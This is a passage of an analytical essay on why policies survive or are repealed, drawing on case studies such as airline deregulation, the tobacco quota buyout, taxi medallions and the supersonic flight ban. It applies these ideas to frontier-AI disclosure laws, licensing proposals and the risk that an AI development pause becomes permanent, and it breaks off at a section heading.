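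Two other studies point to the importance of who holds power. *After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, followed federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found that changes in the partisan make-up of Congress strongly affected how long they lasted. It rejected the common belief that federal programmes never die. Sharece Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017) examined executive orders. A president can revoke a predecessor's order without a vote in Congress, yet such revocations are uncommon, so legislative obstacles can't be the only reason that old decisions survive. But none of these repeal studies can show whether a later government would have adopted the same policy anyway, so they measure the durability of policies but not their persistence.

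Counts of formal repeals also miss much of what governments undo, so a law recorded as surviving for fifty years may have lost most of its force long ago. After the 2024 election, Ragusa gave the Inflation Reduction Act a good chance of surviving the next Congress, partly because repeal would hurt companies and districts that received its subsidies. The same article warned that Congress can in effect repeal a law by amending it, withholding money or letting its authority lapse. In 2025, Congress did not fully repeal the Act, but its cuts removed much of what the Act did.

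### What age can reveal

Each account makes a prediction about how the chance of repeal changes as a policy gets older:

| Account | What changes with age | Chance of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of interest groups (Peltzman) | Nothing, unless the groups or their stakes change | Flat |
| Growing waste (Becker) | The policy costs its opponents more | Rises |
| One-off investment (Coate and Morris) | Firms move, then stay where they are | Falls once, then flat until equipment wears out |
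| Increasing returns (Pierson) | People keep adapting to the policy | Falls until adaptation levels off |
| Fading attention (Freitas-Groff) | Interest returns to its usual level | Falls soon after adoption, then flat |

Ragusa's curve is hard to reconcile with a chance of repeal that stays flat or keeps rising, which counts against the simplest versions of Peltzman's and Becker's accounts. The curve does little to distinguish between the other three accounts, because they all predict that the chance of repeal falls.

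The repeal rate can fall over time even if no law becomes harder to repeal. Suppose a legislature passes 500 unpopular laws, each with a 10 percent chance of repeal every year, and 500 popular ones, each with a 1 percent chance. In the first year it repeals about 55 of the 1,000, or 5.5 percent. After twenty years, about 61 of the unpopular laws and 409 of the popular ones remain, and the legislature can expect to repeal about ten of these 470 in the next year, or 2.2 percent. The rate has fallen by more than half because most of the unpopular laws are gone, although each remaining law is as likely to be repealed as when it passed.

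Statistical models can adjust for differences between laws that researchers have measured, such as the size of the majority that passed them, but not for unmeasured ones. The same problem affects Freitas-Groff's finding that the gap between proposals that passed and those that failed closes more slowly as time passes. It does not affect the gap itself, because proposals that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed should include the same mix of strong and weak policies.

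A better test would compare policies of the same age that differ in how much people have invested in them. Coate and Morris's model implies that policies with more investment will last longer. The attention account predicts no difference if people think about all of them equally little. None of the studies described here measured such investment. So far, fading attention is the best-supported explanation for the survival of the typical state measure, and there is good evidence for policy feedback in the case of a large pension. The case for sunk investment as a general cause of survival still depends more on theory and individual examples.

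Most of this evidence concerns public spending rather than rules that restrict an industry. Campbell studied a pension, Gill and colleagues studied money for land, and Berry, Burden and Howell studied federal programmes. Freitas-Groff's sample covers many kinds of law, but has too few measures in any one field, such as pollution regulation, to show whether that field follows a different pattern.

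Repeal rates could differ greatly between benefits and restrictions. Ragusa points out that ending a benefit costs a few people heavily and gives everyone else a little, which is a poor way to win votes. Repealing a restriction on an industry often does the reverse. The firms gain a great deal and know it, while the people the rule protected may not notice the loss, so by Olson's reasoning repeal should be easier. Two of the landmark laws that Ragusa lists as repealed in the late 1990s were restrictions, one on banks and one on drivers' speed, and both had lasted well beyond the ten years in which he finds repeal most likely. If restrictions in general have such determined opponents, repeal rates drawn from pensions and other spending will understate how likely restrictions are to be repealed.

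## How each account expects a policy to end

In the public choice account, organised beneficiaries keep a policy in force, so it should end when they lose the means or the motive to defend it. In the increasing returns account, a policy lasts because people have adjusted to it, so it should end when leaving becomes easier or staying becomes less useful. The accounts therefore suggest different strategies for repeal, which can be tested against the ways several American policies have ended.

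### Routes that follow from public choice

The most direct strategy is to pay a policy's defenders to give it up. A wasteful policy costs the public more than its beneficiaries gain, so in principle the public could compensate them in full and still come out ahead. In the first example from Coate and Morris's model, the policy costs citizens 9, and a firm that has already moved would lose 7 without it. Citizens could pay the firm 7 and still gain 2. Paying only 3, enough to cover the firm's move back, would not work because the firm would still be willing to spend 4 to keep the policy.

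Arel-Bundock and Pelc (2023), in *Buy-in for Buyouts*, trace this idea to the economist Nicholas Kaldor. In 1939 Kaldor used the example of the Corn Laws, which had protected British landowners from foreign grain. A government that repealed them could tax the people who gained from cheaper bread to compensate the landowners. Kaldor declined to say whether it should, because he considered that a political question.

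A government can also give advance notice instead of compensation. The owner of the $1 million taxi permit in the earlier example loses all of it if the city ends the limit at once. If the city announces that the limit will end in ten years, she keeps collecting $50,000 a year until then. At 5 percent interest, that income is worth about $386,000 today, so she loses $614,000. With thirty years' notice, she loses only $231,000. Taxpayers pay nothing, but passengers pay the higher fares for longer, and the owners have thirty years to get the decision reversed.

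Sometimes reformers only need to wait, because competition can use up the rent a rule creates. Firms that are barred from cutting prices often compete by offering better service, which raises their costs. Once the rule no longer brings them much profit, they have less reason to pay to defend it.

Reformers can also look for losers with a lot at stake. A steel tariff may cost a household a few dollars a year but cost a carmaker millions, and the carmaker can afford to lobby against it.

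Newcomers may sell a substitute that the rule does not cover. Customers switch to it, the rent falls, and the established firms have less reason to defend the rule. But those firms may persuade the government to extend the rule to the newcomers. When trucks began to take freight from the American railways, the government regulated the trucks too.

### Routes that follow from increasing returns

If a policy becomes harder to leave each year because people adjust to it, it is easiest to change before they have adjusted. In the earlier example of two competing technologies, a subsidy of 7 was enough to win over every user at the start, but later it took more than 26. A legislature that doubts a new rule should therefore review it before firms build the plant that the rule requires.

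A shock can raise the losses from keeping a policy or destroy the assets that people built around it. The US government had limited the interest that banks could pay depositors since the 1930s. In the late 1960s market rates rose sharply, and unregulated institutions soon offered several percentage points more than banks could. Depositors withdrew their money, and the government lifted the limits in 1980 and 1982. Public choice can explain this repeal equally well, since limits that had once suited the banks were now driving away their customers.

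Reformers can also develop an alternative that costs less to switch to. In the exhaust-testing example, a better method would have saved the state $80 million but required $100 million of new stations. If engineers found a way to adapt the old stations for $60 million, the state would gain by switching, even if nobody's political influence had changed.

Historical institutionalists also describe ways of changing a policy without repealing it. In layering, legislators add new rules beside the old ones. For example, a government that is afraid to cut a state pension might offer tax relief on private savings and later find that fewer voters depend on the pension. In conversion, people use an existing rule for a new purpose, as Pennsylvania did when it used its flood tax to fund general government.

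Policy drift, a term associated with the political scientist Jacob Hacker, occurs when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effects. Congress left the federal minimum wage at $7.25 an hour from 2009 to at least 2025, while prices rose by about half. The wage therefore bought about a third less, although nobody had voted to cut it. Opponents of a policy can cause drift deliberately by blocking updates to it.

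James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen argued in *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) that the likely kind of change depends on whether defenders can block a formal change and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation. If defenders can block change, Mahoney and Thelen expect layering where the rule is precise and drift where it is loose. If defenders cannot block change, Mahoney and Thelen expect a precise rule to be replaced and a loose one to be converted.

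### Policies that undermine their own support

Adjustment to a policy can weaken it as well as strengthen it. Jacobs and Weaver (2010) argue in *Policy Feedback and Policy Change* that negative feedback, in which a policy weakens its own support, is probably very common, although most research has concentrated on positive feedback. Patashnik likewise finds in *Limiting Policy Backlash* that policies sometimes provoke opposition that threatens them.

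A policy may impose losses that organised groups did not foresee when they accepted it. Politicians may draw attention to the losses it causes, knowing that voters tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Experience with the policy may also reveal alternatives that nobody considered at the start.

These effects can occur alongside increasing returns. Suppose each year under a policy adds $5 million to the cost of leaving it and $8 million to the present value of what the country would save by leaving. The net benefit of leaving then grows by $3 million a year, even though leaving becomes more expensive. A scholar who measured only the rising cost of leaving would wrongly expect lock-in.

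Negative feedback does not always lead to change either. If voters resist whenever a tax goes up and complain about poor services whenever it goes down, the tax may stay near its present level for decades. Jacobs and Weaver therefore question equating positive feedback with stability and negative feedback with change. Daugbjerg and Bazzan's *When negative feedback becomes self-undermining* uses a case from environmental regulation to examine how negative feedback can end a policy.

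The routes differ in what an observer should see before a policy ends:

| Route | Account | What should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Buyout | Public choice | Defenders agree terms and stop lobbying |
| Shrinking rent | Public choice | Profits or permit prices fall |
| Organised losers | Public choice | A group with large losses begins to lobby |
| Newcomers outside the rule | Public choice | Customers move to a substitute |
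| Early action | Increasing returns | Few people have invested in the policy |
| Shock | Increasing returns | A sudden event makes staying more expensive |
| Cheaper switching | Increasing returns | An alternative already works on a small scale |
| Layering, conversion, drift | Increasing returns | The policy's effects change before its text does |
| Self-undermining feedback | Either | Losses grow as the policy ages |

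### Airline deregulation

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act of October 1978 phased out these powers, and the Board closed at the end of 1984. Public choice could not easily explain why Congress had ended regulation if it served the airlines.

Peltzman (1989), in *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation*, argued that the airlines' rent from regulation had disappeared. Baily (1989), in *Summary of the Papers*, reports Peltzman's estimate that regulation had brought airlines and their employees about 10 percent of revenue until the late 1960s. Airlines then competed for passengers by adding flights, and the average share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s.

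An airline can stop profiting from a fare rule even if the fare stays the same, because its profit also depends on how many seats it fills. Suppose flying one seat costs an airline $50.40, whether or not anyone sits in it, and the regulated fare is $100. With 63 percent of seats full, the cost per passenger is $80, and the airline makes $20 on each. With 48 percent full, the cost per passenger rises to $105, and the airline loses $5 on each.

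Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk gave a different explanation in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985). According to McDonnell's summary in *What caused airline deregulation*, the industry had captured its regulators, but politicians used hearings and congressional oversight to hold the regulators to account for protecting it. Economists supplied the reformers with analysis, and the economist Alfred Kahn became head of the Board. In *The Economics and Politics of the Slowdown in Regulatory Reform*, Noll also attributes the reforms of the late 1970s largely to economic research.

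The research had good evidence because the Board did not regulate flights within a single state. Airlines that flew only within California offered low fares and were generally profitable, as was Southwest in Texas from the early 1970s. Politicians could therefore point to an alternative that already worked. Owen observes in *What Makes Reform Happen* that groups in regulatory proceedings usually present their interests as matters of fairness and efficiency. Airlines that defended the rules in those terms were vulnerable to evidence that unregulated flights were cheaper.

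Peltzman's explanation does not easily explain why most of the large airlines opposed the bill if regulation no longer benefited them. United was the best-known exception. Tullock's trap may explain their opposition. Airlines that earned only normal profits still had fleets, routes and labour contracts suited to the old rules, and they could lose heavily if the rules changed. If so, losing a rent is not enough to make firms stop defending a policy.

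Peltzman conceded that trucking did not fit his theory. Unionised truckers earned over 30 percent more than they would have without regulation, and their advantage was growing, yet Congress deregulated trucking in 1980. Roger Noll and Michael Levine, two economists who discussed his paper, also disputed the airline evidence, arguing that the gains from regulation were rising when deregulation came. They added that the railways, which Peltzman counted as a success for his theory, had been losing money for years before Congress deregulated them.

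Derthick and Quirk's account fits the trucking case better, because it does not require the rent to have disappeared. Shrinking profits may have weakened the airlines' resistance, but they cannot explain why reform reached several industries in different conditions within a few years.

Kahn's experience also bears on how fast to repeal a policy. The Board began to allow more competition under its existing powers, a form of conversion, before Congress changed the law. In *The Theory and Application of Regulation* (1986), Kahn recalls that he had meant to deregulate gradually, partly to give a sheltered industry time to adapt, but concluded after some months that partial deregulation "created more problems than it solved". If the parts of a system depend on one another, as North argued, removing them one at a time may be more disruptive than removing them all at once.

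Congress did compensate small towns, one group of likely losers, by guaranteeing them at least some air service for ten years, with subsidies where necessary. It later extended the programme and then made it permanent, so ending the original long-lived policy created a new one.

### The tobacco buyout and the price of a promise

The buyout that ended tobacco quotas is the clearest American example. From 1938, quotas limited how much tobacco farmers could sell, which kept the price up. Each quota belonged to the owner of a particular farm, and many owners leased theirs to other people to grow the crop. Like Tullock's permit owners, people who had bought land with a quota had already paid for the income the quota would bring.

 

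Congress abolished the quotas in October 2004, and the 2005 crop was the first in more than sixty years to be planted without them. Quota owners received $7 for each pound of quota and growers $3, spread over ten years. For a leased quota of 10,000 pounds, the owner therefore received $70,000 in all and the grower $30,000. The payments came to nearly $10 billion, which the government collected from cigarette makers and importers. This was close to Kaldor's scheme, because the cigarette makers stood to gain from cheaper leaf, though they could pass some of the charge on to smokers.

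The number of farms growing tobacco fell from about 57,000 in 2002 to about 16,000 in 2007, and the quotas have not returned. Wool producers, by contrast, lost their payments in the 1990s without a buyout and regained a programme within a few years. Two cases cannot show that compensation made the difference. Tobacco quotas had also shrunk by about half in the years before the buyout, as manufacturers bought more foreign leaf, so quota owners had less to defend and good reason to accept a buyout.

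Legislators often refuse to buy out a policy's beneficiaries even when keeping the policy costs more. Arel-Bundock and Pelc describe a 1985 proposal to replace American farm supports with temporary payments to farmers. Republicans rejected it because it would have cost $51 billion over three years, but the existing programme then cost $25.8 billion in the first year alone.

Arel-Bundock and Pelc surveyed 6,000 American adults in three rounds to find out whether voters would accept buyouts. One proposal would spend $80 billion on closing coal-fired power plants, and respondents read that these plants were causing $309 billion a year in health costs. Another would spend $10 billion to overcome the tax-preparation industry's resistance to automatic tax returns, which would save $2 billion a year. Excluding neutral answers, 61 percent supported the coal buyout and just over half supported the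 tax buyout.

Support for the coal buyout was about 0.7 points higher on a ten-point scale when the money went to workers instead of companies. The most common objection was that the recipients did not deserve it. A less common, more practical objection was that paying one industry would encourage others to hold out for money. But the companies may be the ones with lobbyists, and if so, the more popular buyout would pay people who cannot deliver the reform.

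The researchers also asked whether people would approve of breaking the promise once the reform had succeeded. In the coal version, the industry had closed its plants in return for five years of payments, and a new government wanted to stop paying after two. Again leaving out neutral answers, 43 percent approved of breaking the promise in the coal case and 50 percent in the tax case. Voters who favoured closing the coal plants would be the ones to offer such a deal, but they were more likely than others to approve of breaking it.

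The fear of a broken promise is realistic. Alberta pledged 1.1 billion Canadian dollars for its move away from coal, and some plants began to shed workers. A new government then abolished the carbon tax that was meant to supply the money, leaving the workers unsure whether they would get support. Arel-Bundock and Pelc suggest paying more of the money at the start. The tobacco buyout protected recipients in another way. They could sell their future payments to a bank for a lump sum, which gave the banks a reason to defend the payments too.

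### Taxi permits after ride-hailing

New York has limited the number of taxis since 1937, and by 2014 a taxi permit, called a medallion, cost more than $1 million. Uber had entered the city in 2011. Its cars could not pick up street hails, but passengers could order them by phone, and the city did not limit the number of cars ordered this way. By 2018 there were about 80,000 such cars and fewer than 14,000 taxis, and medallions were selling for less than $200,000.

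The city never repealed the taxi limit. The limit still protected the right to pick up people in the street, but that right was worth far less once passengers could summon a car with an app. This is drift in Hacker's sense, and public choice also predicts it when newcomers find a way round a rule.

Ride-hailing also changed who could organise. In 2015 the mayor proposed limiting the growth of companies such as Uber. Uber used its app to ask passengers to object, and the city dropped the plan. Passengers had been the large, scattered group that loses from a taxi limit, and now a company with a great deal at stake could reach them at almost no cost.

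The established owners still had some power. In 2018 the city limited the newcomers too, by stopping most new licences for ride-hailing cars. Many medallion owners had borrowed heavily and faced ruin, and the city later backed a programme to reduce their debts. This was in effect a partial buyout after years of hardship. The Australian state of Victoria acted more deliberately. In 2017 it abolished its taxi licence limits, paid owners 100,000 Australian dollars for a first licence and less for others, and funded the payments with a levy on trips.

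### Recombinant DNA: a restriction that loosened quickly

Airlines, tobacco growers and taxi owners all benefited from the rules that governed them, but the people bound by a safety restriction usually want it gone. In July 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. After a conference at Asilomar in California, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in June 1976 that prohibited some experiments and required one of four levels of laboratory containment for others.

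The NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially in January 1979 and again in the early 1980s. Most routine experiments soon needed few special precautions, though the guidelines still exist.

Several conditions made this easier than repealing a typical law. The scientists were already working in the field, knew exactly how the rules hindered their work and sat on the committee that advised on revisions. The NIH could change the guidelines without a vote in Congress, which had considered binding legislation in 1977 but passed none. Most importantly, the guidelines allowed much of the research to continue under containment, so scientists could gather evidence about the danger. The evidence was largely reassuring.

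A public choice explanation would focus on the scientists' influence, and an increasing-returns explanation would focus on how little anyone had invested in the rules after three years. Either factor may have contributed, but the simplest explanation is that people adopted the restriction because they suspected a danger and relaxed it when the danger seemed smaller. The case shows that a restriction can be temporary, but not what would have happened if the evidence had stayed unclear.

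### Supersonic flight: a restriction that lasted half a century

Aircraft flying faster than sound produce shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying that fast over the United States without special permission. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, attributes the ban to surveys in which the public objected to the noise.

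The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts that in 1973 researchers could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and the technology of the time could not reliably control it. The agency therefore banned the speed that caused the boom, while acknowledging that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. A rule that limited noise would have allowed sufficiently quiet supersonic aircraft without being amended.

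For decades the agency revisited only related questions. In 1986 it asked for information about future supersonic aircraft, and in 1990 it proposed noise limits for their take-offs and landings. It withdrew that proposal in 1994, saying it needed more research. Congress told the agency in 2018 to take the lead on supersonic policy, and in 2021 the agency simplified applications for test flights, but the general ban remained.

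President Trump ordered its repeal on 6 June 2025. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* gives the deadline as 3 December 2025, but the agency did not publish its proposal until 2 July 2026. Under the proposal, aircraft could exceed the speed of sound if the boom's pressure at the ground stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, roughly a twentieth of what Concorde produced. One way to do this is to fly high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air below, which can bend the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground.

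The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 that would require the agency to lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved its own version in July. The public could comment on the agency's proposal until 17 August. DLA Piper (2026) still described the rule as pending on 25 August, more than eight months after the President's deadline for repeal. Even a president's order does not immediately end a rule that an agency must replace through a formal procedure.

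### Can a ban prevent its own opposition?

The firms that a restriction binds usually oppose it with determination, but a ban that comes early enough may prevent those firms from existing. This argument reverses Coate and Morris's model.

Suppose that flying over land would bring an aircraft maker $15 billion, and that developing a suitable aircraft costs $12 billion. Repeal would be worth $15 billion to a maker that had already developed one, but only $3 billion to a maker that still had to pay for development. If repeal would take $5 billion of lobbying and concessions, only the first maker would find it worthwhile. The second would also have to consider that rivals could enter the market after it had paid for the campaign.

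Under these assumptions the ban passes the counterfactual test. If the government adopts it before the industry invests, firms never make the investment, so nobody has enough at stake to get the ban removed. If the government waits, the maker develops its aircraft and may be able to block a ban later.

The FAA's estimates are consistent with this idea. It expects the new rule to save the industry about $1.6 million, all from processing fewer flight authorisations. Today's operators would gain very little compared with what future manufacturers hope to earn. But the agency did not estimate those future earnings, so its figure is a poor guide to the total value of repeal.

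The history only partly fits the model. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban, so the ban did not create the gap by itself. Britain and France built Concorde, but it remained a small and expensive service even on the Atlantic routes where it could fly at full speed. Fuel costs and noise would have held the industry back under any rule. Many people who live under flight paths also still have good reason to want protection from sonic booms, and a policy that lasts because people support it is not locked in.

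The ban also allowed opponents to emerge, because it did not apply over the ocean and the agency could authorise tests. Boom Supersonic, an American start-up founded in 2014, designed an airliner for ocean routes and flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, a few months before the President's order. Without these exceptions, the company might not have existed, and there might have been no evidence that quiet supersonic flight was possible.

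The most important difference between the two cases is that the 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA restricted researchers who were already at work but let them keep producing evidence, whereas the 1973 ban on supersonic flight left few firms with a reason to produce any. A ban can therefore plausibly outlast the reasons for it by preventing an industry from forming, but supersonic flight is a single case, and there are several other explanations for why that ban lasted.

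### Where the accounts give different advice

Paying a group to drop its opposition helps end a policy only if that opposition is what keeps the policy in place. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, though nobody earned a rent from it, and 83 percent of voters rejected a switch to the right in a 1955 referendum. Paying bus companies for new vehicles with doors on the other side could remove one objection, but the companies would still have to drive on the left until everyone else switched. Everyone had to switch together, so the government ordered all traffic to change sides early on 3 September 1967.

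Setting a common end date would do little to end a limit on the number of taxis. Each owner would lose her rent on that date whatever the other owners did, so she would use the time before it to fight the decision.

Some policies combine the two problems. Suppose a worker pays $5,000 a year towards today's pensions. If the government replaces the scheme with private savings but honours its promises to pensioners, she may have to keep paying that $5,000 and save another $5,000 for her own retirement. Compensating a pensioners' organisation might end its campaign against the change, but it would not relieve her of the double cost.

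The accounts also have different implications for when to act. Under public choice, it sometimes makes sense to wait, because a smaller rent is cheaper to buy out, as it was for tobacco quotas in 2004. Under increasing returns, it is usually better to act soon. If a buyout becomes $2 million cheaper each year while the cost of converting equipment rises by $3 million, every year of waiting adds $1 million to the cost of leaving. Reformers therefore need to know whether the defenders' profits are falling faster than other people's investments are growing, which they can't learn from a falling permit price alone because it reflects only the profits.

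## What would hold a frontier-AI regime in place

Opponents of a pause on AI development often argue that a government that imposed one would never lift it. If they are right, a government cannot safely restrict AI first and relax the rules later. But a disclosure law, a licence and a pause differ greatly in who would defend them and how much people would adjust to them. People also defend and adjust to a policy of leaving developers unregulated.

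### The argument that a pause would become permanent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when AI far more capable than humans should arrive, counting only the interests of people now alive. His models often favour a pause of months or a few years once such a system is nearly ready. But he warns that a brief moratorium could harden into a "de facto permaban". The argument for permanence has four premises:

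1. A government pauses frontier training until a set date, or until developers show that new models are safe.
2. When the time comes to lift the pause, the people in charge prefer to wait a little longer.
3. They, or their successors, have the same preference at every later review.
4. Nobody outside the pause can carry on developing AI, and nobody subject to it is strong enough to end it.

Bostrom explains the second and third premises with the example of a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. People often give the present much more weight than any later time. Suppose that lifting a pause has an immediate cost of 10 and later benefits of 15, and that officials count everything after this year at half its value:

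lift this year = −10 + ½ × 15 = −2.5

lift next year = ½ × (−10 + 15) = +2.5

Decision-makers decide to lift the pause next year, but a year later they face the same numbers and put it off again. Bostrom adds that this could happen even if nobody is inconsistent, because each new group may have its own reasons for delay.

Lifting a pause may also become more dangerous over time. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, expects the computing power that a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years. After ten years of paused training, developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money, and AI might improve abruptly once they were free to use it. A government that feared such a jump would have more reason each year to keep the pause. This is the only part of the argument that involves path dependence in the narrow sense.

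Belrose nevertheless expects a realistic pause to come under pressure to end quickly, because some countries would stay out of it and catch up. A worldwide pause could last, but Belrose thinks the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny.

Bostrom also thinks the danger depends on the kind of pause. If a leading developer pauses alone, its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a popular movement that stigmatises the technology. He considers permanence most likely under a strictly enforced international ban, which would stop development everywhere. Without such a ban, he expects competition to prevent endless delay.

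One reply is that a conditional pause is meant to last until developers meet its condition. If governments keep it because they still can't tell whether new models are safe, it survives for its original reason and is not locked in. That is fair, but a condition nobody could ever meet would amount to a ban, so lawmakers would have to say in advance what evidence would be enough.

Other critics doubt that governments will restrain AI enough in the first place. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser civilisation would probably hold back AI development considerably, but is fairly pessimistic about achieving this in practice. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom objects to Bostrom's paper as a whole and calls its case for moving quickly abhorrent in present circumstances.

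Permanence also requires renewal to be almost certain. If a pause expires each year unless the legislature renews it, and each renewal has a 70 percent chance, the pause has about a 3 percent chance of surviving ten renewals. To have an even chance of surviving all ten, it would need about a 93 percent chance at each one.

Germany's nuclear policy is an example of a temporary pause that became a ban. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the government ordered the country's oldest reactors shut for three months, and they never reopened. Parliament voted that summer to close the rest by 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023. But an earlier government had already legislated a phase-out in 2002, and many Germans had opposed nuclear power for decades, so the pause may have affected little more than the timing.

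### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Much of this was already common practice. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules, including six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in Seoul in May 2024. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and reduce risks. The states' strictest proposals failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice became law.

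Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on its safety framework and testing, and would spend $9 million of that without the law. Repeal would save it only $1 million a year, which is *r* in the earlier condition for when a complying firm defends a rule. But its advantage over rivals, *a*, is also small, because SB 53 covers only developers with revenue of at least $500 million a year, so it doesn't burden start-ups. Large developers therefore have little reason to fight for or against such a law.

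Companies had begun these practices voluntarily, so many might continue them after repeal. The law could then be durable without being very persistent, because adopting it would have changed little. Its main lasting effect would come from duties that companies had not already accepted, such as reporting incidents to the state.

Widespread adoption of the EU's code may likewise reflect how easy the code was to accept, rather than investments that companies have made and would fight to protect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary, although the obligations in the EU's AI Act are mandatory. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' own safety frameworks already had much in common with the code.

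Illinois has gone further with a law, signed in July 2026, that is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Developers will also pay fees to cover the law's administrative costs, the Daily Herald reported, so its administrators will depend less on the state's general budget.

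OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, but TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to its audits because auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, according to the Springfield Business Journal. California's legislature had added an audit requirement to SB 53 and then removed it. New York dropped one from its RAISE Act after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

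The audit requirement in the Illinois law could give auditors a reason to defend it. If ten developers each paid $3 million a year for audits, audit firms would earn $30 million a year. That is small compared with the developers' revenue, but a few specialised firms might depend on it, and by Olson's reasoning they would find it easy to organise. Auditors had much less to defend in California and New York, where no mandatory audits had yet begun.

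Evaluators' skills are not very specific to Illinois, however. The EU's code also requires outside evaluation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already considered safe and for developers who can't find qualified evaluators. A US government centre has agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The more work evaluators can find elsewhere, the less they lose if one state repeals its law.

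Coordination gives developers a reason to support keeping the rules that states share. New York adopted California's revenue threshold, and Illinois modelled its law on both states' laws. A developer that can use nearly the same safety framework in three states has reason to want a fourth to adopt the same rules. But a federal law with the same duties would be just as convenient. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Coordination could therefore help preserve disclosure duties even as it helps end the state laws that introduced them.

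### Licences

The United States does not require a licence to release a frontier model. The closest proposal is a bill under negotiation in the Senate. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block unsafe releases, though companies could challenge those decisions in court. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

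A power to block models can fade through drift more easily than a licensing requirement can. If an agency with a blocking power loses its staff, it stops blocking models, and developers release them freely. Under a licensing system, an agency without staff approves nothing, which tightens the restriction and will provoke developers to seek the system's reform or repeal.

Stigler would expect established companies to welcome a licence that kept out competitors, and OpenAI did call for licensing in 2023. But waiting for approval may cost them more than the protection is worth. Suppose a developer releases one new model a year, and each would earn $2 billion a year more than the model it replaces. If approval takes three months, the delay costs $500 million. With another $50 million for the application, *r* is $550 million a year. The developer should defend the licence only if weaker competition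 is worth more than that.

A licence for a single model would also be unlike a taxi permit, which can bring in rent for decades, because it would lose most of its value when a better model appeared. Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. The developer's skill in getting models approved would last longer. Its staff would learn which tests the examiners require, how to document results and how to answer objections. A new competitor would have to learn all this before it could sell anything, so the protection might grow as the rules became more complicated.

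Licensing could favour established technologies as well as established firms. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that the first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, which they can use to lobby for standards that suit their technical approach. Later entrants then have reason to copy that approach even if another might work better. Examiners could reinforce this by designing their tests around the models they already know. Callander considers this kind of lock-in pure waste, whereas lock-in through learning at least improves the technology in use.

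The evaluators' position would depend on how they were paid under the law. In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had circulated a draft federal bill, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers periodically. Developers could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Such evaluators would have good reason to defend mandatory evaluation but less reason to demand rules that their clients disliked, so they might help keep a weak system in place.

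Critics of Anthropic's draft bill feared something similar. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill would arguably make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now, and could forestall stronger regulation later. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted in law. The company said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

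Hashim argues that a weak rule could produce lock-in. Once Congress passes any AI law, its members may feel they have dealt with the issue, and states may no longer be free to try something stricter. The timing makes this more plausible. Early in 2026, Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, predicted a brief opportunity for legislation after the November elections, before the presidential primaries made compromise difficult. A law passed in that period might go years without serious revision, but it might also create an agency that later gathered evidence for stricter rules.

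Licensing can also come close to a ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* blames the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for preventing any nuclear plants from being built between 1975 and 2023. This is an exaggeration, since dozens of reactors begun under earlier permits opened in those years, and high construction costs also discouraged new ones. But the owners of existing plants kept their right to operate when new projects became difficult. Strict licensing can thus hold back new entrants while existing licence holders continue to operate.

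### A pause on training

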